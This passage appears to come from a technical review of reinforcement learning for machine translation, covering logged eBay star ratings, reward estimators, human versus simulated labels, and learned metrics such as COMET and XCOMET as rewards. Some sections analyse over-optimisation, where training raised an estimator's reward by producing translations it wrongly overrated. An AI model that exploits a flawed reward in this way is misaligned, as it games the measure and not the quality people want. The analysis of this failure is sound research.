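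The last row of the table shows the second degenerate solution. Once "light snow" has a probability of zero, $V$ is 0.9 whether "heavy thunderstorm" has a probability of 1 or 0.01, and the derivative of $V$ is zero. A third logged translation with a reward of 0.8 would lose probability as soon as $V$ exceeded 0.8, even though it is good. To maximise the objective, a policy only has to keep some probability on one top-rated translation and give none to logged translations with lower ratings. Developers can stop training before the policy reaches this point.

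*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026), a paper on estimating a policy's reward from logs, describes self-normalisation as a standard tool whose bias vanishes as the log grows. But that guarantee assumes that the old system sampled its translations, in which case the weights average 1 for every policy. In a log of best translations, the denominator is the total probability of those translations, and training can shrink it. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a related failure in recommender systems, where a policy can increase its estimated reward by moving away from the logged data.

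Calculating the denominator over the whole log at every update requires too much computation for neural systems, so the eBay researchers normalised over batches of 30 titles instead. A four-star translation then loses probability in a batch of five-star translations and gains it in a batch of one-star ones. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, calculated the denominator over the whole log with slightly older parameters. But their update treats it as a constant, so it only rescales the plain update and no longer subtracts an average. They acknowledge that the method loses its formal justification and rely on its experimental results.

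### Rewards for translations outside the log

When training lowers the probability of "light snow on the coast", the log gives no information about what should replace it. The probability might go to "light rain", but it might equally go to "heavy snow", which is worse. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler therefore added a reward estimator $\hat r$, trained on the log, to form the *doubly controlled* objective:

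$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(r_i - \hat r(y_i)\big)\,\bar p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + \sum_{y \in S(x_i)} \hat r(y)\,p_\theta(y \mid x_i)\Big]$$

Here $\bar p_\theta$ is the self-normalised probability and $S(x_i)$ is a set of possible translations of the source. The second term rewards translations that the estimator scores highly, whether or not they are in the log. The first term corrects the estimator wherever a real rating exists. Suppose the estimator gives "light rain" 0.8, "light snow" 0.3 and "heavy snow" 0.2. The second term then favours "light rain". If the logged rating for "light snow" is 0.1, the estimator scored it too high, and the first term contributes 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

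Lawrence and colleagues tested these objectives on statistical translation systems, using sentence-BLEU as the logged reward. A German–English system that had not been adapted to TED talks started at 22.76 BLEU. It gained 0.67 with self-normalisation alone and 1.41 with the estimator. The gain rose to 2.02 when they scaled the estimator's contribution to minimise variance, compared with 2.82 for training on references. When they logged sampled translations instead of the most probable ones, the highest gain was almost the same, at 2.09. The lack of exploration did little harm here, but these systems had only about a dozen adjustable weights, and every logged sentence helped to set them.

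### What customers' stars measured

On eBay's Spanish site, a customer could hover over the machine-translated title of a product to see the English original. Five stars then appeared with an invitation to rate the translation. The log contained 69,412 titles, about two thirds of which had only one rating. Where a title had several ratings, the researchers averaged them. More than half of the titles, 40,064, had a rating of five stars.

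Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, following detailed instructions. A translation had to contain all the information in the original to get four stars, and also had to read well to get five. Their agreement was still low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12. Kappa corrects for chance, as Krippendorff's alpha does, but it treats a difference between four and five stars as no smaller than one between one and five. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the alphas from the controlled study.

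The annotators' average ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with the customers' ratings. Random error in the annotators' own ratings would hide part of any real relationship, so this doesn't prove that the stars contained no information about quality. In a second test, three other annotators saw 2,000 customer ratings and were asked only whether they agreed with them. They agreed with each other much better on this simpler question, with a kappa of 0.45, but their majority vote supported just 42.3% of the customers' ratings. They mostly accepted high ratings and rejected low ones. Since the sample was balanced and the full log was not, the annotators would probably have accepted a larger share of the full log. However, the low ratings, which a learner needs to find out what to avoid, were the least credible.

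One title listed three varieties of bush bean: "Yellow Berggold, Purple King and Green Top Crop". Customers gave its translation one star, while the annotators gave it an average of 4.66. The translation had moved "King" from the purple variety to the end of the title and left "Bean Bush" in English, so the annotators' rating looks generous. Many eBay titles are strings of keywords like this one, which makes it hard to say what a good translation would be.

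Customers may also have been rating something other than the translation. Kreutzer and colleagues mention the photograph, the product itself and satisfaction with the purchase as possible influences. If customers gave five stars because they liked the product, collecting more ratings would only measure the product's popularity more precisely.

### An estimator that learned little from stars

The researchers trained one estimator on the star ratings and another on sentence-BLEU scores. Both resembled the estimators in the controlled study but had no recurrent networks. The results below are for titles outside the training data, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

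| | Star ratings | Sentence-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Training titles | 62,470 | 60,000 |
| Mean squared error | 0.162 | 0.010 |
| Average error for one title | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Pearson correlation with the actual score | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The estimator trained on sentence-BLEU explained about 78% of the variation in BLEU scores, while the one trained on stars explained 1.5% of the variation in star ratings. The two had similar amounts of data, so a shortage of ratings doesn't explain the gap. Even a perfect estimator of translation quality would correlate poorly with ratings this noisy, but the star estimator was also a poor guide to quality when the researchers used it for training.

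Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the estimator's weakness to the large variance and skew of the ratings. An estimator that can't identify which titles will get high ratings defaults to predicting the average. The average in this log was high, so the estimator gave bad translations high scores too. The researchers had tried to counter the skew by giving rare ratings more weight in training.

### Real, shuffled and simulated ratings

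The starting model had learned from 2.7 million sentence pairs, none of them product titles. Kreutzer and colleagues trained it on the star ratings, and then on the same ratings randomly reassigned to different translations. If the ratings contain useful information, shuffling them should make the result worse.

They repeated the comparison with sentence-BLEU as a noise-free rating to test whether the method itself could work on product titles. The table gives results for 1,000 unseen titles. TER is per 100 reference words, and lower is better.

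| Training | BLEU, stars | TER, stars | BLEU, simulated | TER, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 57.58 | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Self-normalised objective | 28.19 | 57.80 | 30.19 | 56.28 |
| Self-normalised, rewards shuffled | 28.19 | 57.64 | 28.20 | 57.89 |
| Doubly controlled objective | 28.41 | 64.25 | 31.11 | 55.05 |
| Online bandit learning | not possible | not possible | 31.78 | 51.11 |

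Training on real star ratings gave the same BLEU as training on shuffled ones. With simulated ratings, shuffling removed all of the 1.81 BLEU gain, so the objective could learn from rewards that reflected translation quality. The doubly controlled objective came within 0.7 BLEU of online learning, even though it had ratings for only one fixed translation of each title.

The estimator trained on star ratings made the translations worse. The average estimated reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 1.49 points from 53.93, while TER rose by almost 7 points. BLEU hardly changed on average, but it varied considerably between the two runs. The researchers found that the estimator greatly overrated translations with serious faults, so training could increase the estimated reward by producing such translations, which is a case of over-optimisation.

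A change to the objective may have contributed to the failure. In these experiments, the researchers subtracted running averages from the logged and estimated rewards instead of using the term $r_i - \hat r(y_i)$, so a low rating no longer directly offset the estimator's high score for the same translation. But the simulation used the same change and still gained 2.73 BLEU, so the change could explain the failure only in combination with a poor estimator.

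The two experiments also used logged translations from different systems. Customers had rated the output of eBay's production system, whereas the simulation used translations from the starting model. Some of the production system's translations were probably unlikely under the starting model, which may have made learning from their ratings harder. Without simulated scores for the production system's translations, it isn't possible to say how much of the failure came from the star ratings alone.

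Learning can also fail when the ratings are noise-free. In a second simulation, on French–English news, BLEU went from 27.55 to 27.54 with the self-normalised objective. The doubly controlled objective reached 28.20, and training on references reached 32.48.

### Better translations without the ratings

Ignoring the ratings worked much better. When the researchers treated all 69,412 logged translations as references, ordinary training raised BLEU from 28.38 to 31.98. They then combined ordinary training with a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy sampled five translations of each title, and the reward for each was its sentence-BLEU against the logged translation. The combination raised BLEU to 34.47 and lowered TER to 47.97.

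The ratings could still have helped to select which translations to imitate. Training only on the five-star translations gave 34.35 BLEU, compared with 34.16 for a random selection of the same size, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test was not very sensitive because 55% of the random selection also had five stars, but training on the entire log scored higher than either.

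The gain came from training on the production system's translations. The starting model had not been trained on product titles, while the production system already used suitable vocabulary and phrasing. Its translations were about as useful for training as human ones. In the simulation, ordinary training on human references for 62,162 titles raised BLEU by 3.34, slightly less than the 3.60 gained from the production system's output.

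This kind of imitation requires a better system to copy, since training a system on its own translations did not help in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments. A company that wants to improve its best system has no better translations to imitate, so the 34.47 BLEU is little evidence of what user feedback could add.

### Rewards from search queries

eBay's search engine provided another signal. When a customer searched in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, the site stored it with the original query. The researchers removed queries that were the same in both languages, and cases where the product title contained hardly any words from the translated query. This left 164,065 titles, 15% of the original collection.

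The reward is the share of words in the customer's search query that appear in the translated title. One customer searched for "candado bicicleta", meaning a bicycle lock, and clicked on a title that contained "bicicleta" but translated "lock" as "cerradura". The title matched one of the two query words, so it scored 0.5. (The paper's formula divides by the length of the title instead, but this example and the reported results fit the share of query words.) Each query in effect supplies a few words of a reference translation, unlike a star rating, which is an opinion about the translation. The customer wrote the query before seeing the product, so the photograph and the purchase couldn't influence it.

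Because queries match individual words, training can reward each matched word separately. Used alone, this reward would teach the policy to output only query words, so the researchers combined it with ordinary training on the logged translations. They also accepted near matches to account for misspellings and different word endings. Their rule allows up to two changed letters even in short words, so any two-letter word matches any other.

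| System | BLEU | TER | Query words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 | 57.58 | 46.0% |
| Logged translations | – | – | 65.3% |
| Trained on logged translations, queries ignored | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.2% |
| Trained on logged translations and query matches | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.1% |

Nearly all of the 6-point gain in BLEU came from imitating the logged translations. The queries added 0.13 BLEU, reduced TER by one point and raised the share of query words by almost 5 percentage points. The last increase was expected, because the system was learning to maximise something close to that share. But the trained system also produced more query words than the production system whose translations it had copied, which would be hard to achieve by imitation alone. The study reports no run with shuffled queries to confirm that the queries caused this improvement.

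The new reward improved some word choices and made others worse. The system learned to translate "drill" as "taladro", the word in the reference translation, instead of "perforadora". For a set of make-up brushes, it correctly chose "brochas" but translated "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable institution. For another product, it included the word "para" ("for") from the query "cajas plasticas para zapatos" but left out "women".

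*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (Kreutzer, 2020), a dissertation, attributes the greater success of implicit feedback to lower noise. That is plausible, but the experiments changed several things at once. The search reward applied to individual words and was always combined with training on logged translations, whereas the star ratings were used as rewards for whole titles without that training. Nobody tested whether the star ratings would have helped under the same conditions.

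Logged human feedback did work as a direct reward in a task where people were asked clearer questions. Lawrence and Riezler trained a system to convert questions about maps into database queries. They split each query into simple statements, such as one naming the town it referred to, and asked people whether each statement was correct instead of asking for an overall rating. People needed an average of 16.4 seconds per query. Each answer rewarded or penalised the corresponding part of the query, and the resulting system was significantly better than both the starting model and a system trained only on the fully correct queries.

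## Human, filtered and simulated ratings compared in one experiment

eBay had plenty of ratings, but many were probably unreliable, so the failure there doesn't show how much a system could learn from better ones. The controlled study of 2018 is a fairer test. Kreutzer and colleagues took the estimators they had trained on 800 rated translations and used them to adapt a translation system to TED talks. They repeated the training with simulated labels for the same translations, and again with rewards computed directly from references.

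### Adapting a general system to talks

The starting model had learned German–English translation from 5.9 million sentence pairs of general WMT text. It scored 27.0 BLEU on 6,750 test sentences from TED talks. Further training on reference translations of 153,000 TED talk sentences raised the score by 7.3 points, to 34.3.

In reinforcement learning, the policy sampled five translations of each German sentence and received a reward for each, minus a running average of past rewards. Five rewards per sentence is more than bandit feedback provides, but an estimator can supply as many as needed. One pass over all the talk sentences would take 765,000 rewards, about 60 times the 12,800 ratings used for the regression estimator's human labels. People couldn't have rated that many samples, so no run in the experiment used direct human rewards for the policy's own translations.

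### Sampling close to the most likely translation

To keep samples close to the estimator's training data, the researchers used a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5. Temperature changes the probability of each word $w$ as follows:

$$p^{\tau}(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/\tau}}$$

Setting $\tau = 0.5$ squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that at each position in a twenty-word translation, the policy gives its first choice a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1. At a temperature of 1, only 12% of samples follow the first choice at every position. At 0.5, the alternative's probability drops to about 0.01, and 78% of samples follow the first choice at every position. All five samples would then be identical for 29% of sentences, leaving no different translations to compare.

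Samples drawn at a low temperature resemble the estimators' training data. The rated translations were the final outputs of two systems, and the auxiliary ones came from the top nine in a ranked list. But a low temperature only keeps samples close to the translations that are currently most probable under the policy. Those translations can change over many updates, so the samples can change too.

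Kreutzer and colleagues found that temperature and learning rate were the most critical settings, but they published results for only one temperature. Kiegeland and Kreutzer later tried several when they adapted a different WMT system to German–English talks. Lowering the temperature from 1.2 to 1.0 to 0.8 raised BLEU from 21.58 to 22.62 to 23.82, even though their reward was BLEU against references and did not come from a reward estimator. They suggested that less exploration suits a model that is unfamiliar with the new text.

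Those runs had no reward baseline, so every bad sample gained some probability, and a low temperature produces fewer bad samples. The runs with a baseline covered a narrower range of temperatures and differed less, scoring 24.53 BLEU at both 1.05 and 1.0, and 24.86 at 0.95. A low temperature can therefore help for reasons unrelated to the estimator. To show that it also works as a safeguard, researchers would have to raise the temperature with both kinds of reward and check whether the system trained with the estimator gets worse faster.

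There is also an argument for more exploration. *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (2022) points out that the peakiness effect already makes the policy explore less as training goes on. Its method samples at a range of temperatures, which also avoids a search for the best one. However, more varied samples would include more translations that a weak estimator can't score properly.

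### The scores

The table gives BLEU on the test talks, averaged over three random seeds for the reinforcement-learning runs. The last column shows how much of the 7.3-point gain from references each method recovered.

| Training | Labels | BLEU | Standard deviation | Share of reference gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 27.0 | – | 0% |
| Direct reward | simulated | 32.5 | 0.01 | 75% |
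| Regression estimator | simulated | 28.2 | 0.09 | 16% |
| Regression estimator | human | 28.1 | 0.01 | 15% |
| Regression estimator | human, consistent raters only | 28.1 | 0.20 | 15% |
| Pairwise estimator | simulated | 27.8 | 0.01 | 11% |
| Pairwise estimator | human | 27.8 | 0.09 | 11% |
| Logged learning | simulated | 27.5 | – | 7% |
| Logged learning | human | 27.5 | – | 7% |
| References for the talks | not applicable | 34.3 | – | 100% |

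METEOR and BEER, two other scores that compare translations with references, showed the same pattern. Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that a small number of human ratings can improve a neural translation system, and that five-point ratings are more suitable than preferences.

Riezler was more emphatic in a 2019 Heidelberg University blog post, *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. He presented the result as a solution to three recognised problems: limited samples, very many possible outputs and no clearly specified reward. He described the estimator as trained on "only 800 cardinal user judgements". This understates the data, because each of the 800 translations had sixteen ratings from recruited students, and the estimator also learned from 90,000 translations scored by sentence-BLEU.

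### Splitting the loss

The system trained on human ratings finished 4.4 points behind the one trained on direct simulated rewards. The run with an estimator trained on simulated labels lies between them, so the loss can be split in two:

$$32.5 - 28.1 = \underbrace{(32.5 - 28.2)}_{\text{estimator instead of direct reward: } 4.3} + \underbrace{(28.2 - 28.1)}_{\text{human instead of simulated labels: } 0.1}$$

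At face value, nearly all of the loss comes from estimation error and almost none from rating noise. Selecting the more consistent raters also brought no improvement. If this is right, a project should pay for more translations to be rated before trying to improve agreement among raters.

The difference of 0.1 is too small to distinguish from zero. The published averages have only one decimal place, so the actual difference could be between 0 and 0.2, and the standard deviation of the simulated-label runs was 0.09. The spread across the three seeds measures only how much training varies. Another group of raters or another 800 translations might have given a different result, and the study covers only one language pair.

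Both parts of the loss also have more than one possible cause.

### Why the direct reward did so much better

The direct reward had references for all the training sentences, whereas the rated translations covered only 400 German sentences from the talks. This shortage of labels could explain much of the 4.3-point difference. In the eBay simulation, where the estimator had 60,000 sentence-BLEU labels, the doubly controlled objective achieved 80% of the gain from online learning. In this experiment, the estimator with simulated labels achieved 22% of the gain from direct rewards. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different texts, languages and methods, but it suggests that an estimator can achieve more of the gain than it did here.

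Comparing translations with a reference also rewards matching the reference's wording, as the candle example showed, whereas a perfect judge of quality would score equally good wordings the same. Over 153,000 sentences, such rewards teach the policy the wording that translators of talks tend to use, which raises BLEU on the test talks. Some of the 4.3 points may therefore reflect wording rather than quality.

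The reward formulas also differed. The direct reward was GLEU, which Google's translation team had recommended for reinforcement learning, while the estimators learned from sentence-BLEU. GLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that the translation shares with the reference, then divides by the total number of such sequences in whichever text has more. "Heavy storm over the capital" matches 7 of 14 sequences and scores 0.50, while "light thunderstorm over the capital" matches 10 and scores 0.71. Their sentence-BLEU scores are 0.53 and 0.75. Both formulas score the mistranslation higher by a similar margin, so the difference in formula probably explains little of the gap.

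The reward that led to 32.5 BLEU scored five translations per sentence. Users would rate only one, so even perfect user ratings could not have supplied that reward. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, five scores per sentence recovered 75% of the gain from references, while a single score recovered only 46%. Applied to the 2018 system, that share would give about 30.4 BLEU. With the estimator trained on human ratings, the system scored about 2.3 points below this rough figure and 4.4 points below 32.5.

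### Why human labels appeared to cost so little

Each human label was an average of ratings from sixteen people, so the labels contained much less noise than individual ratings. A translation service would rarely get that many customer ratings of the same translation.

When Nguyen and colleagues simulated individual ratings, human-level variance reduced their system's gain by about 30%. They called their algorithm robust to such feedback, but in 2020 Kreutzer and colleagues cited the same simulations as an example of how badly translation systems handle human-level noise. A 30% reduction in the 2018 experiment's 5.5-point gain would be about 1.7 points, far more than 0.1.

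The auxiliary data that all the estimators shared may have hidden further differences. Kreutzer explains in her dissertation that this data was used partly to keep the estimators aligned with the BLEU evaluation, because the estimator trained on eBay's stars had behaved very differently from BLEU. Similar BLEU scores across the estimators would therefore be unsurprising, whichever labels the rated translations had.

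The published results don't include an estimator trained on the auxiliary data alone, or one trained with the human ratings shuffled. Without such a run, we can't tell how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the ratings. If the auxiliary data alone would produce 28.1 BLEU, the human ratings contributed nothing. The claim that a system can learn from 800 rated translations depends on ruling this out.

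Other choices in the experiment favoured the simulated labels. All three evaluation scores compare translations with references, as sentence-BLEU does, and no human raters judged the final systems' translations. A system that had learned what raters value, such as complete content, might have received a lower BLEU score because its wording differed from the reference.

Kreutzer's dissertation reports that raters in the rating study only slightly preferred the translations from the system trained on talks, although its BLEU on talks was 7.3 points higher. One of that system's errors was to translate the composer Bach as a stream in a sentence about modern pianos. The rated pairs were not a random sample, so the ratings and BLEU scores aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to treat equal BLEU as equal quality.

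The training also depended indirectly on references. The researchers used a development set of 6,969 talk sentences with references to choose the temperature and learning rate and to decide when to stop training. They tuned the estimators on another 1,200 translations of talks. A developer with ratings but no references would have to make these decisions some other way and might train for too long.

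Filtering had little room to help, since it had barely changed the reliability of the averaged labels or the estimator's correlation with edit distance.

### Scores, preferences and the log

The regression estimators led the pairwise ones by 0.4 BLEU with simulated labels and by 0.3 with human labels. The gap appears even without human raters, so it probably comes from how the estimators learned rather than from how well people judge single translations or pairs. The pairwise estimators had half as many labels, and their simulated preferences covered only a narrow range. Kreutzer adds that their predictions failed to capture fine differences in quality.

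In the experiment, estimators that correlated more strongly with edit distance produced better translation systems. But their correlations form only two clusters, one for regression and one for the pairwise models, so the apparent link could come from any difference between the two methods. Kreutzer writes that the general relation between the reliability of ratings and improvements in translation "remains open".

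Logged learning gained only 0.5 points, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. They saw the larger gains with estimators as evidence that an estimator helps to generalise from a small set of ratings. But the estimators also used the auxiliary data and let the policy train on sentences outside the log.

Even the half-point BLEU gain may not come from the ratings. Half of the logged translations came from the system trained on reference translations of talks. The policy could have improved by imitating those translations, as the eBay system did when it trained on its log without the star ratings. This would explain why human and simulated labels both gave 27.5 BLEU. A run with shuffled ratings would have tested this explanation.

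The simulation did correctly predict the order of the methods. With either type of label, regression came first, pairwise estimation second and logged learning last. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) makes a similar check for language models that follow instructions, comparing how several training methods rank with simulated preferences and with human ones. Simulated labels can be useful for choosing a method even if they don't predict how large the gain from human feedback will be.

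### Later experiments with better and worse labels

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the full comparison, or an experiment that increases the number of rated translations from 800 to measure how quickly BLEU rises. Kiegeland and Kreutzer came closest, but they used only direct simulated rewards. They included the constant-reward run that the 2018 experiment lacked, and it produced almost no gain in a new domain. This result makes it unlikely that the 5.5-point gain from direct rewards was the side effect of sampling that Choshen and colleagues describe. The result is weaker evidence about the 1.1-point gain, which came from a much less informative reward.

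*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) varied label quality more systematically in language models, training one reward model on the original preference labels and another on the same labels with 30% randomly reversed. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the first reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the policy trained with the second. A separate model, standing in for a human expert, gave the second policy lower scores late in training than it had earlier.

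This is consistent with the small disadvantage of human labels in 2018, because averaging greatly reduces errors. If each of fifteen voters has an independent 30% chance of choosing the worse translation, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time.

Random reversals also don't necessarily change how a reward model ranks two outputs. If everyone prefers one output and 30% of the labels are reversed, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which still favours the preferred output. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) similarly found that reward models were robust to reversed labels up to a point, although their predicted preferences moved towards 50%. But with limited data, a reward model may learn individual reversed labels, and those errors can affect the policy repeatedly during training. Testing the reward model alone is therefore not enough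 to show that label noise is harmless.

Noise can also do lasting damage when training uses direct rewards. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines reasoning tasks in which a program checks a model's answers. It found no safe level of noise. Performance was measurably worse with 20–30% wrong labels, and with 50% noise, modified training algorithms still performed 3.1% to 7.3% worse than the standard algorithm with clean data. Like a fixed estimator's mistakes, these wrong labels don't average out over rounds.

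For her dissertation, Kreutzer moved on to a different kind of human feedback, in which ten people marked or corrected errors in English–German translations of talks. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The annotators agreed less on markings than on corrections, but either kind of feedback improved the translation system. She also found that markings simulated from references could be too harsh. For example, "Hazara-Bevölkerung", a valid translation of "Hazara population", was marked as an error. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) later proposed training translation systems directly on the error marks that professional annotators make for WMT.

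Other researchers avoided collecting new ratings for a reward estimator. *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF* (2024) trained a reward model to prefer human translations to machine translations, which requires references but no raters. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) collected 1,000 expert ratings for each of two language pairs, but used them to check whether existing metrics could replace human raters. Learned metrics had already been trained on far more human judgments than one project could collect, and *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) gives this as a reason to use them as rewards instead of training an estimator from scratch.

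## Learned translation metrics as rewards, and how their gains are checked

When researchers began using existing learned metrics as rewards, they compared one metric with another rather than human ratings with simulated ones. Human judgment influenced the reward only through the metric's training data. This also made gains harder to evaluate, because the metrics used as rewards are also the usual measures of success.

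### BLEU and COMET as rewards

*Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* tests BLEU, COMET and COMET-QE (a version of COMET that needs no reference) as rewards. The researchers first trained T5, a general-purpose language model, on reference translations. They then trained it with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a policy-gradient reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They also used COMET-QE to select training pairs from the two larger datasets, keeping 500,000 of 4.5 million for English–German and 300,000 of more than 40 million for English–French.

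The same metrics can also improve translations without reinforcement learning. In *reranking*, the system produces many candidates, here 100 per sentence, and uses a metric to choose which one to output. With COMET-QE, it chooses the candidate with the highest score. COMET needs a reference, so *minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding uses the candidates as references for one another and outputs the one with the highest average score.

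| Method | German BLEU | German COMET-QE | German BLEURT | French BLEU | French COMET-QE | French BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.45 | 42.0 | 75.9 | 35.62 | 13.5 | 68.1 |
| RL, BLEU reward | 35.55 | 45.0 | 76.1 | 36.26 | 17.5 | 67.7 |
| RL, COMET reward | 35.90 | 44.1 | 75.7 | 36.62 | 17.4 | 67.6 |
| RL, COMET-QE reward | 35.96 | 44.7 | 75.9 | 36.25 | 17.7 | 68.1 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 31.46 | 53.8 | 75.9 | 29.99 | 39.1 | 66.2 |
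| MBR decoding with COMET | 33.58 | 47.9 | 76.5 | 34.89 | 27.0 | 69.8 |

The researchers concluded that learned metrics are more suitable rewards than BLEU, but their results give this only modest support. Training on BLEU raised COMET-QE scores about as much as training on COMET-QE did. Training on COMET-QE produced a BLEU score 0.41 points higher than training on BLEU did on the German data above, but the two scores were within 0.05 points on the French data and on both sets of TED talks. The more useful finding is that COMET-QE did about as well as BLEU without using any reference translations during reinforcement learning.

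One result raises the doubt that Choshen and colleagues had raised about BLEU, that the gains may not depend on what the reward measures. When the researchers skipped data selection for French, the starting model scored 31.49 BLEU, and all three rewards raised this by about 4.0 points. Such different rewards would be unlikely to produce the same gain if it depended on what each one measures. A run with a constant reward would have tested this.

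Reranking with COMET-QE raised the COMET-QE score much more than reinforcement learning did. For French, the score rose from 13.5 to 39.1, but BLEU fell by 5.6 points. BLEURT, another learned metric, also fell, by 1.9 points, which suggests that the lower BLEU didn't just reflect different wording. Reinforcement learning produced small gains in COMET-QE without these losses. It was also faster to use once trained. For German, training took 288 minutes, after which the system translated 2,999 test sentences in 5 minutes. Reranking the same test set took about three hours.

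### From error spans to a reward for each word

A single score for the whole translation doesn't show the learner which words were wrong. Petrushkov and colleagues simulated users who highlighted correct words, and newer metrics can mark errors automatically. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used one such metric, XCOMET, which predicts where a translation contains errors and whether each is minor, major or critical.

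XCOMET marks errors by character position, while the policy generates *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Each token takes the severity of the worst marked error it overlaps. The rewards are fixed at 8 for a correct token, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major error and 1 for a critical error.

If XCOMET marked "light" in "light thunderstorm over the capital" as a major error, the five words would earn 2, 8, 8, 8 and 8, a total of 34. "Heavy storm over the capital", with a minor error, would earn 36, and the correct translation 40. With the earlier probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the expected total is

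$$0.2 \times 40 + 0.6 \times 36 + 0.2 \times 34 = 36.4.$$

PPO uses a critic, like the one in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, to predict the rewards still to come. After "light", the system has received 2 and a perfect critic predicts another 32, so the word's weight in the update is 2 + 32 − 36.4 = −2.4. The remaining words have a weight of zero because their rewards are exactly what the critic predicted. With a perfect critic, a single reward of 34 at the end of the sentence would give the same weights. Token-level rewards help because a real critic has to learn to predict rewards, which is easier if the reward drops at the word that caused the problem.

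The gain depends heavily on the reward values chosen. On English–French talks, the system scored 86.01 on COMET-22 before reinforcement learning and 87.17 after training with the rewards above. With the standard MQM penalties (0, −1, −5 and −25 from correct to critical), it scored 85.97. Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to the smoother steps of their own scale. But another scale they tried, −1, −2, −4 and −8, also doubles at each step, and it gave only 85.90. The sign of the rewards may matter more. Each token's reward adds to the total, so all-positive rewards favor longer translations and all-negative rewards favor shorter ones. Ramos and colleagues say that PPO's limit on each update reduces this length bias.

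Token-level rewards can also miss omissions, because an error span consists of words in the translation and an omission may leave no wrong words to mark. Every word of "Find out how you would survive", the fluent half-translation that had divided the raters in 2018, could receive a reward of 8.

The next table compares sentence-level and token-level XCOMET rewards for English–German. Two professional translators gave the human ratings on a scale of 0 to 100.

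| | References only | Sentence-level reward | Token-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WMT 2018 sentences, NLLB model* | | | |
| COMET-22 | 87.18 | 87.18 | 88.27 |
| XCOMET | 94.97 | 95.55 | 96.18 |
| CometKiwi-23 | 72.57 | 72.84 | 75.16 |
| First translator | 64.5 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| Second translator | 54.2 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| *WMT 2024 passages, Tower model* | | | |
| COMET-22 | 72.18 | 72.73 | 74.66 |
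| Average human rating | – | 80.3 | 82.6 |

On the 2018 sentences, all three metrics scored the token-level reward clearly higher than the sentence-level reward. Neither of the two translators who rated 200 of these sentences preferred it. One rated the two methods equally, and the other rated the sentence-level reward 1.5 points higher. Both translators rated both methods above training on references alone. They put the improvement from the sentence-level reward at 2.3 and 3.4 points, although COMET-22 showed no change.

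Human raters gave higher scores to translations from the system trained with the token-level reward on the 2024 test, which contained longer passages. This fits the argument that a single score is least informative for a long text. But the evidence is weaker than the automatic scores suggest, because it comes from one language pair and 200 passages. If the difference between a rater's scores for two translations of the same passage has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference over 200 passages has a standard error of 20/√200 = 1.4 points, so a difference of 2.3 points could easily arise by chance. Halving the standard error would take 800 passages.

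On the French talks, BLEU rose by about a point with the token-level reward, but chrF fell from 67.6 to 60.1, and this drop remains unexplained. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the system had learned to convey meaning in words that differ from the reference, but that should have lowered BLEU too. The drop also appeared with all the other reward scales, including those that did not improve COMET-22. The researchers checked cases of falling chrF against human ratings and found that the translations had improved, but those cases came from the English–German test, where average chrF had gone up.

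### Reward mixtures in current systems

Developers of recent systems seldom rely on one metric. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Google Translate Research Team turned Gemma 3, a family of open language models, into translation systems. The team first trained the models on translations, then used reinforcement learning with five rewards.

| Reward | What it scores | Applies to | Reference |
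|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-QE | overall quality, learned from human ratings | whole text | no |
| AutoMQM | errors and their severity, learned from MQM annotations | tokens | no |
| chrF | character sequences shared with a reference | whole text | yes |
| Naturalness rater | phrases a native speaker wouldn't use | tokens | no |
| General reward model | reasoning, instruction following and other abilities | whole text | not stated |

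The model itself rates naturalness when prompted to act as a judge. The training procedure turns the whole-text scores into a single weight shared by all tokens, then adds each token's own weight. If a translation is better than expected overall, with a weight of +0.3, but AutoMQM gives "light" −0.8, that word ends up with −0.5 and the others keep +0.3. The last reward guards against the model losing its other skills as its translation improves.

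For each source text, the team generated 128 translations with Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the best one, according to MetricX-24-QE, as the reference for chrF. The chrF reward is therefore less independent of MetricX than it looks, because it also favors wording that MetricX rated highly.

Reference-based and learned scores appear together elsewhere too. According to Wang, Meng and Zhou (2026), in *DeepTrans*, a system called MT-R1 combines BLEU with CometKiwi, while another, R1-T1, uses COMET alone. They considered such metrics unreliable for literature and used a large language model, DeepSeek-v3, as the judge instead. Their system writes down its reasoning before it translates. DeepSeek-v3 scores the translation from 0 to 100 and rates the reasoning as 0, 1 or 2, and the total reward is

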